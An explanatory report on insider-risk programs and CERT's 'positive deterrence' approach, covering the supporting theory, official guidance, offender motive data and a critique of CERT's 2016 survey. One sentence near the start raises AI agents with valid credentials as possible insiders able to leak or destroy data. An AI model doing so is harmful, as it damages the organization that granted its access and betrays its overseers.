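# Positive deterrence and workforce engagement in insider-risk programs

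## What insider-risk programs do and what positive deterrence adds

An insider-risk program is the staff, rules and tools an organization uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by people who have legitimate access to it. US government agencies that handle classified information must run one, and so must their cleared contractors. Many private companies have also set one up to limit theft, fraud and sabotage. Most programs work mainly through controls, such as rules, technical limits, monitoring and sanctions, that put external pressure on people to comply.

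A second approach, positive deterrence, uses workforce practices, such as fair treatment and supportive supervision, to reduce insider risk by making people want to act in the organization's interest. Researchers at the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research center funded by the US Department of Defense, have promoted it since about 2015. They want programs to keep their controls and add these practices.

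### Insiders and the harm they do

In *Understanding Insider Risk*, a CERT briefing, Osterritter (2022) defines insiders as employees, contractors and business partners who have or used to have authorized access to an organization's critical assets. CERT defines an insider threat as the potential for such a person to use that access in a way that harms the organization, on purpose or by accident. Insider risk is the potential for loss if that happens.

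Other agencies use the words differently. *Secure your team*, a guide from the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), defines an insider threat as a person or group that intends to cause harm or is likely to. A manager told to "reduce the threat" might look at working conditions under CERT's definition but look for a suspect under New Zealand's, so it helps to check which definition a writer is using.

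Some practitioners now extend the word "insider" to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with their own tools and access. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, makes that case in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). An agent with valid credentials can leak or destroy data, but the theories behind positive deterrence are all about human employees.

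A case from CERT's files illustrates the kind of threat these programs face. A computer engineer went on medical leave, claiming to have tuberculosis and meningitis. During the leave, the engineer downloaded proprietary documents from outside the United States, met with foreign firms and took a job with one of them. Back at work, the engineer asked for access to information on future products, downloaded more than 200 technical documents unrelated to the job, and was recorded by security cameras carrying two large bags of proprietary material out of the building. The engineer resigned the next day, then came back to download more. The scheme ended when a random search at the airport, just before the engineer's flight out of the country, turned up trade secrets worth $600 million.

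Losses on that scale are presumably rare, but insider incidents are common. In the US surveys from 2004 to 2018 that Osterritter charts, between 34 and 55 percent of organizations had experienced one. According to NZSIS, insiders cause harm by accident or carelessness more often than deliberately.

### Controls and the fear of getting caught

A program cannot eliminate insider risk, because the organization needs its insiders. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020), another CERT briefing, describes the goal as reducing the risks to critical assets to an acceptable level.

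The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for US federal agencies by the interagency National Insider Threat Task Force, describes how these programs usually work. A central office, called the hub, collects personnel records, security and counterintelligence files, data from monitoring software on classified networks, and tips from colleagues. Analysts search across these sources for anomalous behavior. Depending on what they find, they may refer the case to the FBI, to an investigative office inside the agency, or to someone who can resolve it administratively. The task force insists that programs monitor anomalous behavior, not people, but employees whose activity is logged may not find this distinction reassuring.

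Theis ties the constraints, monitoring and punishment in such programs to deterrence theory, the idea from criminology that people obey because they fear being caught and punished. On this view, a would-be thief weighs the gain against the penalty and the chance of escaping it. Monitoring raises the chance of getting caught, and sanctions make the penalty more severe. Technical limits belong to the same group of controls but work differently, because a blocked USB port prevents copying through that port regardless of what the employee wants or fears.

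This kind of deterrence works only if insiders weigh the consequences and decide not to act. A stiffer penalty may not deter someone who expects to flee the next day or is too angry to care. Theis himself warns that adding controls does not necessarily make an insider threat less likely. CERT researchers add that relying too heavily on controls can alienate the staff whose loyalty an organization needs.

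### Other reasons to follow a rule

The case for a second approach starts from the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1958 distinction between compliance, identification and internalization, three ways people come to go along with what others want of them. For example, employees who merely comply with a rule against emailing sensitive files to a personal account do so to earn a reward or avoid punishment. Those who identify with the organization follow the rule to keep up a relationship they value, and those who have internalized the organization's goals follow it because protecting the files already matters to them.

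All three employees behave the same way while somebody is checking. They behave differently when nobody is, or when the rule doesn't cover some new way of moving files around. Controls work through compliance, so they affect only what the organization can observe and punish. CERT's researchers hope to use the other two routes as well, since an employee who wants the organization to do well needs less watching.

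The usual explanation for why better treatment would produce that attitude is the norm of reciprocity, the widely shared expectation that people return what they receive. People feel obliged to repay good treatment with effort, loyalty and some care for the other party's interests (positive reciprocity), and entitled to repay injury with injury (negative reciprocity). Social exchange theory applies this norm to employment, treating the job as a continuing exchange in which much of what each side owes the other is not in any contract. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), the main CERT study of the subject, also draws on research into these unwritten expectations, which psychologists call the psychological contract. Employees who think the employer has broken it can turn against the organization.

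The two forms of reciprocity imply different benefits from supporting employees. If the positive form has the larger effect, better treatment should make ordinary, contented staff more careful with the organization's property. If the negative form does, better treatment mainly removes grievances, and the security benefit comes from the small number of people who would otherwise have had one. Both could be true at once, but anyone deciding where to spend money on support would want to know how much each contributes.

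### Support, justice, engagement and connectedness

The central concept in CERT's work is perceived organizational support, the extent to which employees believe that the organization values their contributions, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. Even a generous counseling service does nothing for perceived support if nobody has heard of it or everyone suspects it of reporting to security. Organizational psychologists have measured perceived support since the 1980s with a standard questionnaire, which has 36 items in its full version and was tested on groups including telephone line workers, law-firm secretaries and high school teachers. Moore and colleagues note that its original purpose was to predict absenteeism. Absenteeism is very different from stealing source code, so the questionnaire's good record elsewhere does not by itself make it a measure of security risk.

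Organizational justice is the perceived fairness of the workplace, and researchers divide it into three kinds. Suppose an engineer loses out on a promotion.

- Distributive justice concerns the outcome: did the promotion go to the person whose work had earned it?
- Procedural justice concerns how the managers decided: did they use accurate and unbiased information, hear the candidates, and allow an appeal?
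- Interactional justice concerns personal treatment: did the manager break the news with respect, and explain it?

An organization cannot promote everyone, so some outcomes will always disappoint people, but it has much more control over its procedures and how it treats people. This gives an insider-risk program a practical reason to care about all three kinds of fairness, particularly when it investigates someone who turns out to have done nothing wrong.

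Perceived support and justice overlap, because the definition of perceived support includes fair treatment and an employee who feels cheated is unlikely to report feeling valued. When a survey links both to lower misconduct, the two results are therefore not independent evidence.

Moore and colleagues name two further ways in which an employee's interests can line up with the employer's. Job engagement is how excited employees are by their work and how absorbed they are in it. Managers can raise it by matching tasks to people's strengths and investing in their professional development. Connectedness with co-workers is how much employees trust the people they work with, feel close to them and want to spend time with them. The suggested practices for increasing it are team building and job rotation. These attitudes don't always go together, since a person can love the work and like the team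 but hold the employer in contempt. CERT's researchers focused on perceived support, partly because earlier research had tied it most closely to counterproductive work behavior. Psychologists use that term for intentional conduct that harms the organization or its members, from slacking to theft and sabotage.

### Why paying people to behave is something else

In 2016, Moore and colleagues at CERT sorted workforce practices into "negative incentives", which try to force employees to act in the organization's interest, and "positive incentives", which encourage them to. They initially put rewards for following security policy, such as bonuses, in the positive group, along with practices that build commitment.

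CERT's later writing reclassified positive reinforcement (rewarding the desired behavior) as a control. Like other controls, it works on the employee from outside. In Kelman's scheme, somebody who locks the screen for a bonus is complying, just like somebody who locks it for fear of a reprimand. In both cases, the organization has to check whether the screen is locked, and the motive goes away when the reward or threat does. The label "positive deterrence" is a little confusing because most readers will associate deterrence with fear. CERT uses it to mean practices that reduce people's desire to do harm.

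The line between positive deterrence and paying for compliance is not perfectly sharp. Osterritter lists performance-based rewards and recognition among the means of positive deterrence, along with justice, respectful communication and support from supervisors. That list is compatible with the distinction if what matters is how employees interpret the money. Employees see fair pay and promotion on merit as signs that the organization values them, which increases perceived support. They see a fee per completed security course mostly as a sign of what the organization is checking. Real pay schemes will often have both effects, and a program manager who wants to know which dominates could ask what staff would do if the payment stopped.

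### From an executive order to positive deterrence

Modern US insider-risk programs date from Executive Order 13587 of October 7, 2011 (the first item in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, 2011). The order required executive-branch agencies with access to classified information to set up programs to detect and prevent insider threats, and it created the task force to help them. A White House policy of November 2012 added minimum standards. Both aimed to protect secrets, and early on they inclined the new field toward gathering information on employees.

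CERT's researchers, who had worked on insider threats since 2001, warned in 2015 that insider-risk programs can have side effects that make the threat worse. The 2016 study combined three case histories, a survey of 23 people from 23 organizations, and a simulation model. It reported a preliminary link between higher perceived support and less insider misbehavior. Two years later CERT added the approach to its practice guide, the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, as the last of 21 recommended practices, which is to adopt positive incentives to align the workforce with the organization. Most of the other twenty are controls, although the two on managing negative issues in the work environment and on organizing tasks to limit stress and mistakes take a similar approach. By 2022 CERT staff had published an article for practitioners on how a program could introduce positive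 deterrence step by step.

The claims also grew firmer over these years. In 2016, Moore and colleagues reported preliminary evidence and warned that their survey results might not generalize. In 2020, Theis still called the deterrent effect "hypothesized". In 2022, Osterritter described positive deterrence as "shown to reduce insider misbehavior". Someone who reads only the 2022 description will be more confident than the 2016 study justifies.

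### What official guidance recommends in 2026

Binding US requirements have barely changed. The National Insider Threat Task Force's 2024 guide covers 26 minimum standards in six categories: senior officials, program staff, employee training, access to information, monitoring of user activity, and analysis and response. None of the six concerns how an agency manages or supports its workforce. The task force recommends a working group that includes human resources, but it defines the group's members as offices that hold information on employees' background, conduct and activities. It thus treats HR chiefly as a source of data, whereas CERT's plans treat HR as a partner that helps to make work better.

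The task force wants employees to see the program itself as fair and respectful of their reputations. It asks for privacy protections, whistleblower protections and unconscious-bias training for analysts. Where monitoring becomes more intrusive, it suggests that a human review decisions that could hurt somebody. These measures apply procedural justice sensibly, but an agency could adopt them all and still treat its staff badly in all other respects.

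Contractors have a shorter list of requirements, which includes no supportive practices. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA)'s *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), issued on May 20, summarizes what firms with security clearances must do: write a plan, appoint a senior official, gather and report indicators of threats, and train program staff and cleared employees.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers voluntary guidance to all kinds of organizations. On September 9, 2026, it updated its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide for the first time since 2020. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists new material on artificial intelligence, remote work, access control, visitor screening and involuntary departures, and summarizes the guide's approach as detection, assessment and risk management. It reports that the advice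 on departures is about cutting off access, recovering equipment and escorting people who return. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* also emphasizes behavioral indicators. Neither article mentions efforts to raise perceived support. News reports can leave out chapters that aren't new, so the omission is weaker evidence than the text of the federal standards. But it is consistent with the four steps on CISA's *Insider Threat* page, which are to define the threat, detect and identify it, assess it and manage it.

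The US government and its partners hold an insider-threat awareness campaign every September, and some of the language around it now refers to engagement. INSA's *National Insider Threat Awareness Month* (2024), a notice from an intelligence-industry association, used "deter" to mean "proactive workforce engagement balanced with a strengthened security posture", which is close to CERT's position. But in its message for the 2026 campaign, the Department of the Navy (2026) told commands to deter threats through "appropriate security countermeasures", including representatives who run awareness and education programs. It also urged sailors and civilians to report worrying behavior early so that "positive intervention" could follow. These statements suggest that no settled official meaning of "deter" includes treating people well, though two organizations' wording two years apart is too little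 to show a trend.

Britain and New Zealand have gone further. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) published five principles for insider risk, which WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026) summarizes for American water utilities. They include supporting staff resilience, building engagement in security and stepping in early when signs of risk appear. NPSA uses "engagement in security" to mean that staff should take an interest in security, whatever they think of their work, so the term differs from job engagement. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Framework* warns, on a page about investigations, that disproportionate reactions to an accusation can leave an "unhappy and disaffected workforce", and that failing to act at all can create a culture where staff disregard the rules. The British model still includes monitoring, and an NPSA booklet on personnel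 security lists the monitoring and assessment of workers as one of seven core elements, alongside security culture.

NZSIS builds its guide on the same five principles and is more concrete. It recommends stigma-free mental-health and wellbeing programs, timely help from line managers, confidential and non-punitive ways to report concerns, and a "no blame" culture in which reporting a colleague counts as helping them. It also says that a clumsy response by the employer can push a troubled employee toward a harmful act. But most of this help is for people who are already under strain or showing worrying behavior, and the organization has to notice them first. CERT's proposal is broader because it calls for better treatment of the whole workforce before anyone gives cause for concern.

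## Deciding which insider threats better treatment can reach

Better treatment can prevent only the harm that worse treatment helps to cause. An engineer who wipes a server after losing a promotion might not have done it under a fairer manager, but someone who took the job on a foreign government's orders will copy the files however fair the manager is. Before paying for supportive practices, program staff should therefore list the threats the organization faces and ask what the insider wants in each case and whether the organization's treatment of that person contributes to that motive.

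Two accounts of insider harm, both based on studies of known offenders, treat grievance as a cause. One covers all kinds of hostile acts, and the other covers only IT sabotage.

### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015) describes four things that tend to build up, in a rough order, before an insider acts. The model is now called the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk, the name Shaw, a psychologist, uses in a later overview.

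1. Predispositions are what the person brings to the job. Examples are a drinking problem, a psychiatric disorder that affects judgment, trouble getting along with people, a history of breaking rules, and ties to criminals or adversaries.
2. Stressors are changes at home, at work or in the person's finances that take effort to adjust to. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee, did most of his spying during the three years in which his wife was dying of cancer.
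3. Concerning behaviors are signs that other people can see, such as absences, arguments with co-workers or security violations.
4. Problematic organizational responses come last. Managers ignore the signs, investigate them badly, or react so harshly that they make things worse.

The insider then plans and carries out the act. Risk grows as the factors accumulate, but very few employees have all four. A good intervention can take someone off the path even at a late stage.

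An employer can't do much about predispositions after hiring. It can ease some of the stressors that arise at work, and it has full control over its own response. Shaw and Sellers describe a company that dismissed its chief information officer for using the position to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and after his capture he said that security staff had humiliated him by treating him abruptly and rudely. Offenders' explanations are often self-serving, and the company had good reason to dismiss him, but it could easily have treated him politely.

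The weak part of the model is the claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." The list of predispositions includes anxiety, extreme shyness and some family visits abroad, so an investigator working backward from an arrest will find at least one in many people's lives. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with these traits offend, and that the ability to predict who will is "not well established". The path is more useful for deciding where to intervene than for identifying suspects.

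### Unmet expectations and IT sabotage

*The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) gives a narrower account of how technical staff come to attack their employers' systems. Andrew Moore led both this CERT study and the later one on positive incentives (2016). His team modeled 30 of the 49 sabotage cases that Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues had examined for the US Secret Service and CERT in *Insider Threat Study* (2005), choosing those with enough detail on file.

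The model begins with an expectation. Suppose a system administrator gets used to storing personal files on the company's servers. Nobody objects, so he comes to expect that freedom and others like it. Then a new supervisor enforces the acceptable-use policy. The administrator becomes disgruntled because he no longer gets what he expected, and he starts missing days, quarreling or doing worse work.

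At this point his managers may punish him. Punishment can stop the bad behavior, or it can make him angrier and lead to more of it. Moore and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on his predispositions. If he stays angry, he may begin technical preparations, such as creating a secret account that will still work after he leaves. In 59 percent of the 49 cases, the attacker was a former employee.

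The administrator's trouble started when nobody enforced the rules. In this model, when managers grant freedoms carelessly, employees' expectations rise and are later disappointed, so offering leniency as "support" could make sabotage more likely. Moore and colleagues recommend clear job descriptions, regular reviews and rules that apply to everyone. For employees who are already disgruntled, they suggest what they call positive intervention, such as counseling through an employee assistance program. They also warn of a "trust trap", in which managers who trust their staff let monitoring lapse, see fewer warning signs as a result, and conclude that their trust was justified.

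These recommendations rest on expert opinion. The case files rarely recorded whether a countermeasure had worked, and Moore and colleagues say they learned much more about what organizations should not do than about what they should do.

A more recent case follows the same pattern. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025), Davis Lu had worked as a software developer for an Ohio company since 2007 when a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and system access. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers and a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The kill switch activated on September 9, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users worldwide. Managers therefore had at least seven months between the reorganization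 and the known sabotage to talk to him about his reduced role or review his remaining system access.

### Where managers could have changed the course of one case

The case of Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, is unusually well documented. A judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, mostly for what the government called the biggest theft of classified information in CIA history (Fortune, 2024). The dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (2024).

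Schulte had fallen out with another developer, and in March 2016 the CIA moved him to a different branch. This was the first point when a manager might have changed what followed. At sentencing, the judge attributed the crime to anger, spite and a perceived grievance against people at the agency who Schulte believed had ignored his complaints about the work environment. A manager could have looked into those complaints, told him the result, and explained which projects and privileges he would lose in the move. Somebody may have done this, but the prosecutors' summary doesn't cover it.

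In April, Schulte used administrator powers he still held to regain control of a project he had lost in the transfer. The CIA noticed, warned him, and ordered that administrator rights move from the developers to another division. In terms of the critical path, this was a concerning behavior followed by an organizational response, and the known part of the response consisted entirely of controls. The warning was reasonable, but an employee who takes back a lost privilege a few weeks after a dispute has also revealed a grievance, and somebody could have addressed it that same week.

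The controls were also incomplete. Before he lost his rights, Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers. On April 20 he used it to copy the unit's entire archive of hacking tools, which he then sent to WikiLeaks. By that evening it was too late for a supportive manager to help, but closing the session would still have helped.

Schulte's predispositions may have mattered more than anything his managers did. He was collecting child sexual abuse images while he worked at the CIA, and after his arrest he tried to leak more secrets from jail. A fair hearing in March might have changed nothing, but it would have cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that the leak cost the agency.

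### How many offenders are disgruntled

The best public data on motive concern espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offenses. Herbig defines disgruntlement as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually about treatment at work. It was the only motive for 11 people and the main motive for another 16, together 13 percent of the group. Including people for whom it was a lesser motive raises the total to 59, or 28 percent. Money was the sole or main motive for about half of the group.

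The balance of motives has shifted over time. Among the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, money was the sole or main motive for 37 percent and divided loyalties (commitment to another country or cause) for about 35 percent. Disgruntlement came third at 15 percent.

The sample contains only people whose cases became public, so it leaves out spies who were never caught, and an angry, impulsive employee may well be easier to catch than a trained agent. Coders also had to infer most motives from press and court accounts, often from what offenders said after their arrest, and Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective. People who spy for money can also have another motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow to pay his debts, later said the money mattered because it meant he was "not a failure".

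The figures are much higher for IT sabotage. Moore and colleagues report that revenge motivated 84 percent of the 49 saboteurs and that 92 percent attacked after a negative event at work, such as a demotion, dispute or dismissal. The figures are high partly because the category includes only insiders whose main goal was to damage the organization or hurt someone, and such people are usually angry about something. The cases are also old, from 1996 to 2002, and Moore and colleagues caution that findings from their method cannot be generalized with any confidence.

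Other people had seen only 57 percent of the saboteurs as disgruntled. If both percentages describe the same 49 people, at least a quarter of them wanted revenge but no one had noticed their discontent. Help that starts only when a manager notices an unhappy employee would have missed these people, which is an argument for treating the whole workforce better, as CERT prefers.

Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80 percent of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. The 59 percent figure from the 49-case study covers all former employees, including those who resigned. The higher figure may come from other cases, but the lower one is safer to use because its sample is clearly described.

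The evidence on theft of information is even more limited. Moore and colleagues list financial problems, greed, revenge, business advantage and the wish to impress a new employer as motives, but do not say how common each is. A program therefore has no good basis for judging whether most of its data thieves are angry.

### Why a high share of aggrieved offenders proves little

In a hypothetical organization with 10,000 employees, 10 commit a serious insider offense, and investigators find that 8 of the 10 had a grievance against the employer. The investigators can't tell whether grievance predicts offending without knowing how many of the other 9,990 employees had one too.

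Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 employees had a grievance. Then 1 in 1,000 aggrieved employees offended, and so did 1 in 1,000 of the contented ones (2 out of 2,000), so a grievance would not help predict who offends. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished 2010 analysis in which 92 percent of insiders had also had at least one negative work event before they passed information to a foreign government. The same problem may well apply to this figure, since such events include disputes and transfers, which many loyal employees also go through. Neither this figure nor the earlier one comes with a comparison group of employees who did no harm.

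Now suppose that only 2,000 employees had a grievance. The rate of offending among them is 1 in 250, against 1 in 4,000 for everyone else, so aggrieved employees are 16 times as likely to offend. Even so, 1,992 of the 2,000 never offend, so a program that investigated all of them would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time and would give many of them a new grievance.

A factor that is useless for picking out offenders can still be worth reducing. If grievance caused the difference in this second example, removing it would prevent seven or eight of the ten offenses, even if no one knew which employees were dangerous. But people who quarrel with everyone collect bad reviews and may also be more inclined to take revenge. In that case, their temperament explains both the grievance and the offense, and better treatment would prevent fewer than seven or eight offenses. Studies of offenders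 alone cannot determine how much of the difference grievance causes.

### Threats that grievance explains badly

Someone who commits fraud usually wants or needs money. Moore and colleagues mention employees with financial problems who found it easy to commit fraud through the systems they used every day. An employer might reach some of these people with confidential debt counseling or an emergency loan. Such help could also matter for espionage, since 68 of the 209 offenders in Herbig's data reportedly had trouble with debt. Someone who steals out of greed has no financial problem to solve, so the program has to rely on controls like requiring two people to approve a payment.

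Recruited insiders respond mainly to what a third party offers them. About 40 percent of Herbig's offenders since 1990 were recruits, and family or friends had recruited two-fifths of those. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, was considering retirement and hoped to move into well-paid consulting. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman, befriended him, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and promised him a partnership in a defense consulting firm. In return Bergersen gave him secret information, believing it was going to Taiwan, but Kuo sent it to China. Herbig lists money, friendship and recognition among Bergersen's motives, but not resentment toward the Pentagon. Better support might have included help with the gambling, though he would have had to ask for it.

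Planted insiders are further out of reach. Herbig mentions Chi Mak, an engineer at a California defense contractor and a sleeper agent who had passed information to China for decades. North Korean IT workers are a more current example. They get remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities, much of their pay goes to the North Korean state, and some also steal data. The theory of reciprocity assumes that employees can choose to return good treatment with loyalty. A worker who answers to a government that controls his pay, and perhaps his family, has very little freedom to do so. Identity checks before hiring are a much better use of the money.

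Leakers who act on conviction are a harder problem because support might backfire. In *Positive Deterrence and its Role in Countering Extremist Acts against Organizations*, Moore (2021) uses psychologist Dominic Packer's model of how members respond when they see a conflict between how their group behaves and how it should behave. Members who identify weakly with the group tend to disengage, while those who identify strongly may go along uneasily or dissent because they care about the group and want to put it right. Positive deterrence aims to strengthen identification, so it could conceivably make a few committed employees more willing to break the rules for what they see as the organization's good.

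Moore offers this as theory and calls for research on where the risk begins to rise and whether perceived support reduces such conflicts at all. He suggests an effective grievance procedure or whistleblower program as an outlet for dissent. A program should also be careful about who it puts in this category. Schulte gave his files to WikiLeaks, as leakers with a cause have done, but the judge saw no altruism in it. Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks an enormous store of US government secrets in 2010, had ties to activist hackers but had also been bullied, demoted and threatened with discharge. Shaw and Sellers note that after a violent episode the Army took away Manning's weapon but not Manning's access to classified systems.

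Careless employees have no harmful motive to remove. They send a file to the wrong address because they are tired, rushed or unsure of the rule. Reasonable workloads could plausibly reduce these mistakes, and employees who don't fear punishment should report them sooner. Accidents are more common than deliberate harm, according to the New Zealand guide, so preventing them or catching them early could be one of the larger benefits of support.

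Support may also help indirectly with insiders whose motives it cannot change. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks on financial-sector systems. In 31 percent of cases, other people had specific knowledge of the insider's plans, and in about two-thirds of those cases, the people who knew included co-workers. Colleagues often keep quiet because they fear retaliation or ruining someone's career. If they trusted the organization to respond fairly, more of them might speak up, whatever the insider's motive.

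### Sorting a program's own threats

The overall value of support depends on how many of each kind of incident an organization has. The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) draws on more than 1,500 cases and lists the main types as theft of intellectual property, sabotage, fraud, espionage and unintentional incidents, with workplace violence as a recent addition. However, these known cases are not a representative sample of incidents in ordinary workplaces. Prosecutions also take years. Lu was sentenced in August 2025 for sabotage in 2019, so even the newest court records are of little use for estimating the mix of incidents in 2025 or 2026. They also leave out nearly all careless mistakes. Security vendors publish more current surveys, but their interest in selling products may bias the results.

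An organization's own incident log is therefore the best place to start. Staff can review several years of incidents, including minor ones, and record the main motive and any secondary motives for each, much as Herbig's coders did. They can enter "unknown" when the motive is unclear. If most of the losses come from mistakes and angry departures, supportive practices deserve a substantial share of the budget. A firm that mainly fears foreign intelligence services should expect less from these practices.

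The judgments in the last column below are estimates based on the motives and cases above, because no study has measured how support affects each threat separately.

| Threat | Likely motive | What support could plausibly do |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by current or former staff | Revenge after losing status, access or the job | A lot, through clear expectations, explained decisions and respectful dismissals, if the organization also cuts off access promptly |
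| Theft of information by departing staff | A new job, money, sometimes revenge | Some, mainly for people who leave angry |
| Espionage by volunteers | Money or divided loyalties, less often disgruntlement | A little, through help with debts and early attention to grievances |
| Espionage by recruited insiders | Money, friendship, recognition | Little directly, though colleagues may report more |
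| Planted insiders, including North Korean IT workers | Orders and pay from someone else | Almost nothing, so identity checks matter more |
| Fraud | Debt or greed | Some for people in financial trouble, very little for the greedy |
| Leaks from conviction | Belief that the organization is doing wrong | Uncertain; trusted channels for dissent may help, but stronger loyalty could backfire |
| Careless mistakes | No harmful motive; stress, haste or confusion | Possibly a lot, through manageable workloads and reporting without blame |

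## What the CERT studies found and how much they show

CERT's evidence for positive deterrence comes largely from a 2016 study by Moore and colleagues, an exploratory project that the Software Engineering Institute funded internally. The team doubted that psychologists' earlier findings on workplace misconduct applied to theft and sabotage by computer, so it gathered evidence from three insider cases and a survey, then built a simulation.

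### Three insiders scored from public records

All three incidents involved disgruntled insiders who had done harm on purpose. Coders read public sources about each person and rated perceived support, job engagement and connectedness with co-workers on a scale from -2 to +2. For support, -2 meant the insider saw the organization as antagonistic, 0 meant it seemed to pay no attention, and +2 meant the insider felt fully supported. The coders used statements from established questionnaires, such as "The organization takes pride in my accomplishments at work", to help them choose ratings, and they had to write down a reason for each one. They rated the early, middle and late parts of each incident separately.

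Perceived support was negative in all three cases, job engagement in two and connectedness in one. Ratings on all three measures fluctuated but tended to fall as the incidents went on. Moore and colleagues were surprised that one insider stayed fairly engaged in the job while working against the employer, and that the other two stayed on fairly good terms with colleagues while betraying their organization and their country. These scores were one reason the team built its survey around perceived support.

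The main result, low perceived support in all three cases, is unsurprising because the team chose disgruntled insiders, who almost by definition feel badly treated by the organization. The selection does not guarantee that they dislike their work or colleagues. The support scale also gives an employee who criticizes the organization as an example of a -2, so an insider who criticized the employer to justify the crime could get a low score for that alone.

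The coders also knew how each story ended and could not question the insiders. Moore's (2017) slide presentation of the study, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat*, lists the lack of interviews as a challenge. The 2016 report has no figures on how often coders agreed, and its descriptions of the scores conflict. The executive summary calls perceived support low but not necessarily extreme, while the conclusion calls it "extremely negative". One of the two insiders described as friendly with colleagues is the only one with a negative score for connectedness.

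The cases show that a person can enjoy the work or get along with the team and still betray the employer, so a program shouldn't assume that a sociable, hard-working employee is safe. It also shouldn't expect team building on its own to prevent sabotage. But the researchers didn't rate any loyal colleagues, so the cases can't show that low support distinguishes offenders from loyal employees.

### A survey of 23 organizations

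Moore and colleagues write that they would ideally have surveyed employees who had committed cyber misconduct and similar employees of the same organization who hadn't, to compare how supported and fairly treated they felt. But few people admit to sabotage in a questionnaire, and an honest answer could lead to an investigation. The team instead asked insider-risk professionals to estimate how often misconduct occurred in their organizations and how supported and fairly treated employees typically felt.

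The respondents came from the Open Source Insider Threat information-sharing group. The team invited them by email and on the group's monthly call in August 2016, and kept the survey open from August 7 to August 30. Respondents needed at least a year with their employer and knowledge of both its management practices and its insider cases. According to Moore's slides, the group had about 90 member organizations. Twenty-five responded, each through one person, and 23 of the responses contained information about misconduct.

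The survey combined three questionnaires, which respondents answered on five-point scales:

- **Perceived organizational support.** The team used the full 36-item version of the standard questionnaire, with statements like "Help is available from the organization when I have a problem." Some items are negative, such as "The organization shows very little concern for me", and the analysts reversed those scores.
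- **Organizational justice.** This 20-item questionnaire dates from 1991. Five items ask about fair outcomes, such as pay and workload, six about fair procedures, and nine about how the general manager treats people when making decisions about their jobs.
- **Cyber misconduct.** The team knew of no existing scale, so it wrote one. It started from a 1961 framework for classifying aggression, drafted more than 40 items, and kept a selection on theft and sabotage. They include wiretapping and plagiarizing a co-worker.

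The support questionnaire has a good reliability record, but employees normally answer it about themselves. CERT rewrote the statements in the third person, so a security manager had to guess what colleagues would say. The team did not check these guesses against employees' own answers.

The misconduct scale had no track record. Three colleagues checked that the wording matched the intended categories, but the team lacked the resources to pilot the scale or test its reliability statistically. Averaging the items also gives equal weight to acts that differ greatly in seriousness, so an organization with a lot of plagiarism could score as high as one with a lot of sabotage.

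### What the slopes mean

The analysts averaged each respondent's answers on each scale, then fitted one straight line relating misconduct to support and another relating misconduct to justice. They used Deming regression, which allows for measurement error in both variables, whereas ordinary regression allows for it only in the outcome. This suits data in which every number is somebody's estimate. However, the method requires the relative size of the two errors, which the team had to estimate from the same 23 responses.

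The slope for support was -1.04, so an organization whose respondents rate support at 4 out of 5 has a predicted misconduct score about one point lower than one whose respondents rate it at 3. The slope for justice was -0.35, so an extra point of perceived fairness goes with about a third of a point less misconduct.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from -2.71 to -0.41 for support and from -0.78 to -0.12 for justice. Moore and colleagues call both results statistically significant because neither interval includes zero. But the interval for support is very wide. An extra point of support could be associated with anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.7 points less misconduct, and 2.7 points is most of the length of the scale. The survey therefore provides some evidence about the direction of the relationship but very little about its size.

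The team was somewhat surprised that justice had the flatter slope, and suggested that covering many aspects of support may matter more than going deeply into fairness. The figures are too weak for that conclusion because the two intervals overlap and a slope does not measure how closely two things are related. If fairness ratings varied more between organizations than support ratings did, the line for justice would be flatter even if fairness predicted misconduct equally well. This comparison is therefore not a good reason for a manager to treat fair procedures as less important.

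### Why the correlation is weak evidence

The biggest problem is that the same person estimated both support and misconduct. A security manager who likes the employer may assume that the staff are content and that misconduct is rare, and one who resents the employer may assume the opposite. Respondents like these would produce a negative slope even if support had no effect on anyone's behavior. Someone who has just dealt with a sabotage case might also infer that the staff are unhappy. Statistical significance doesn't rule out these biases, because it only addresses chance, not errors that most respondents share.

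The sample was not random, so Moore and colleagues warned against generalizing from it. All the respondents belonged to one group with a professional interest in insider threats, and about three-quarters of the group's member organizations did not take part. People who already believed that bad management causes insider incidents may have been more willing to respond.

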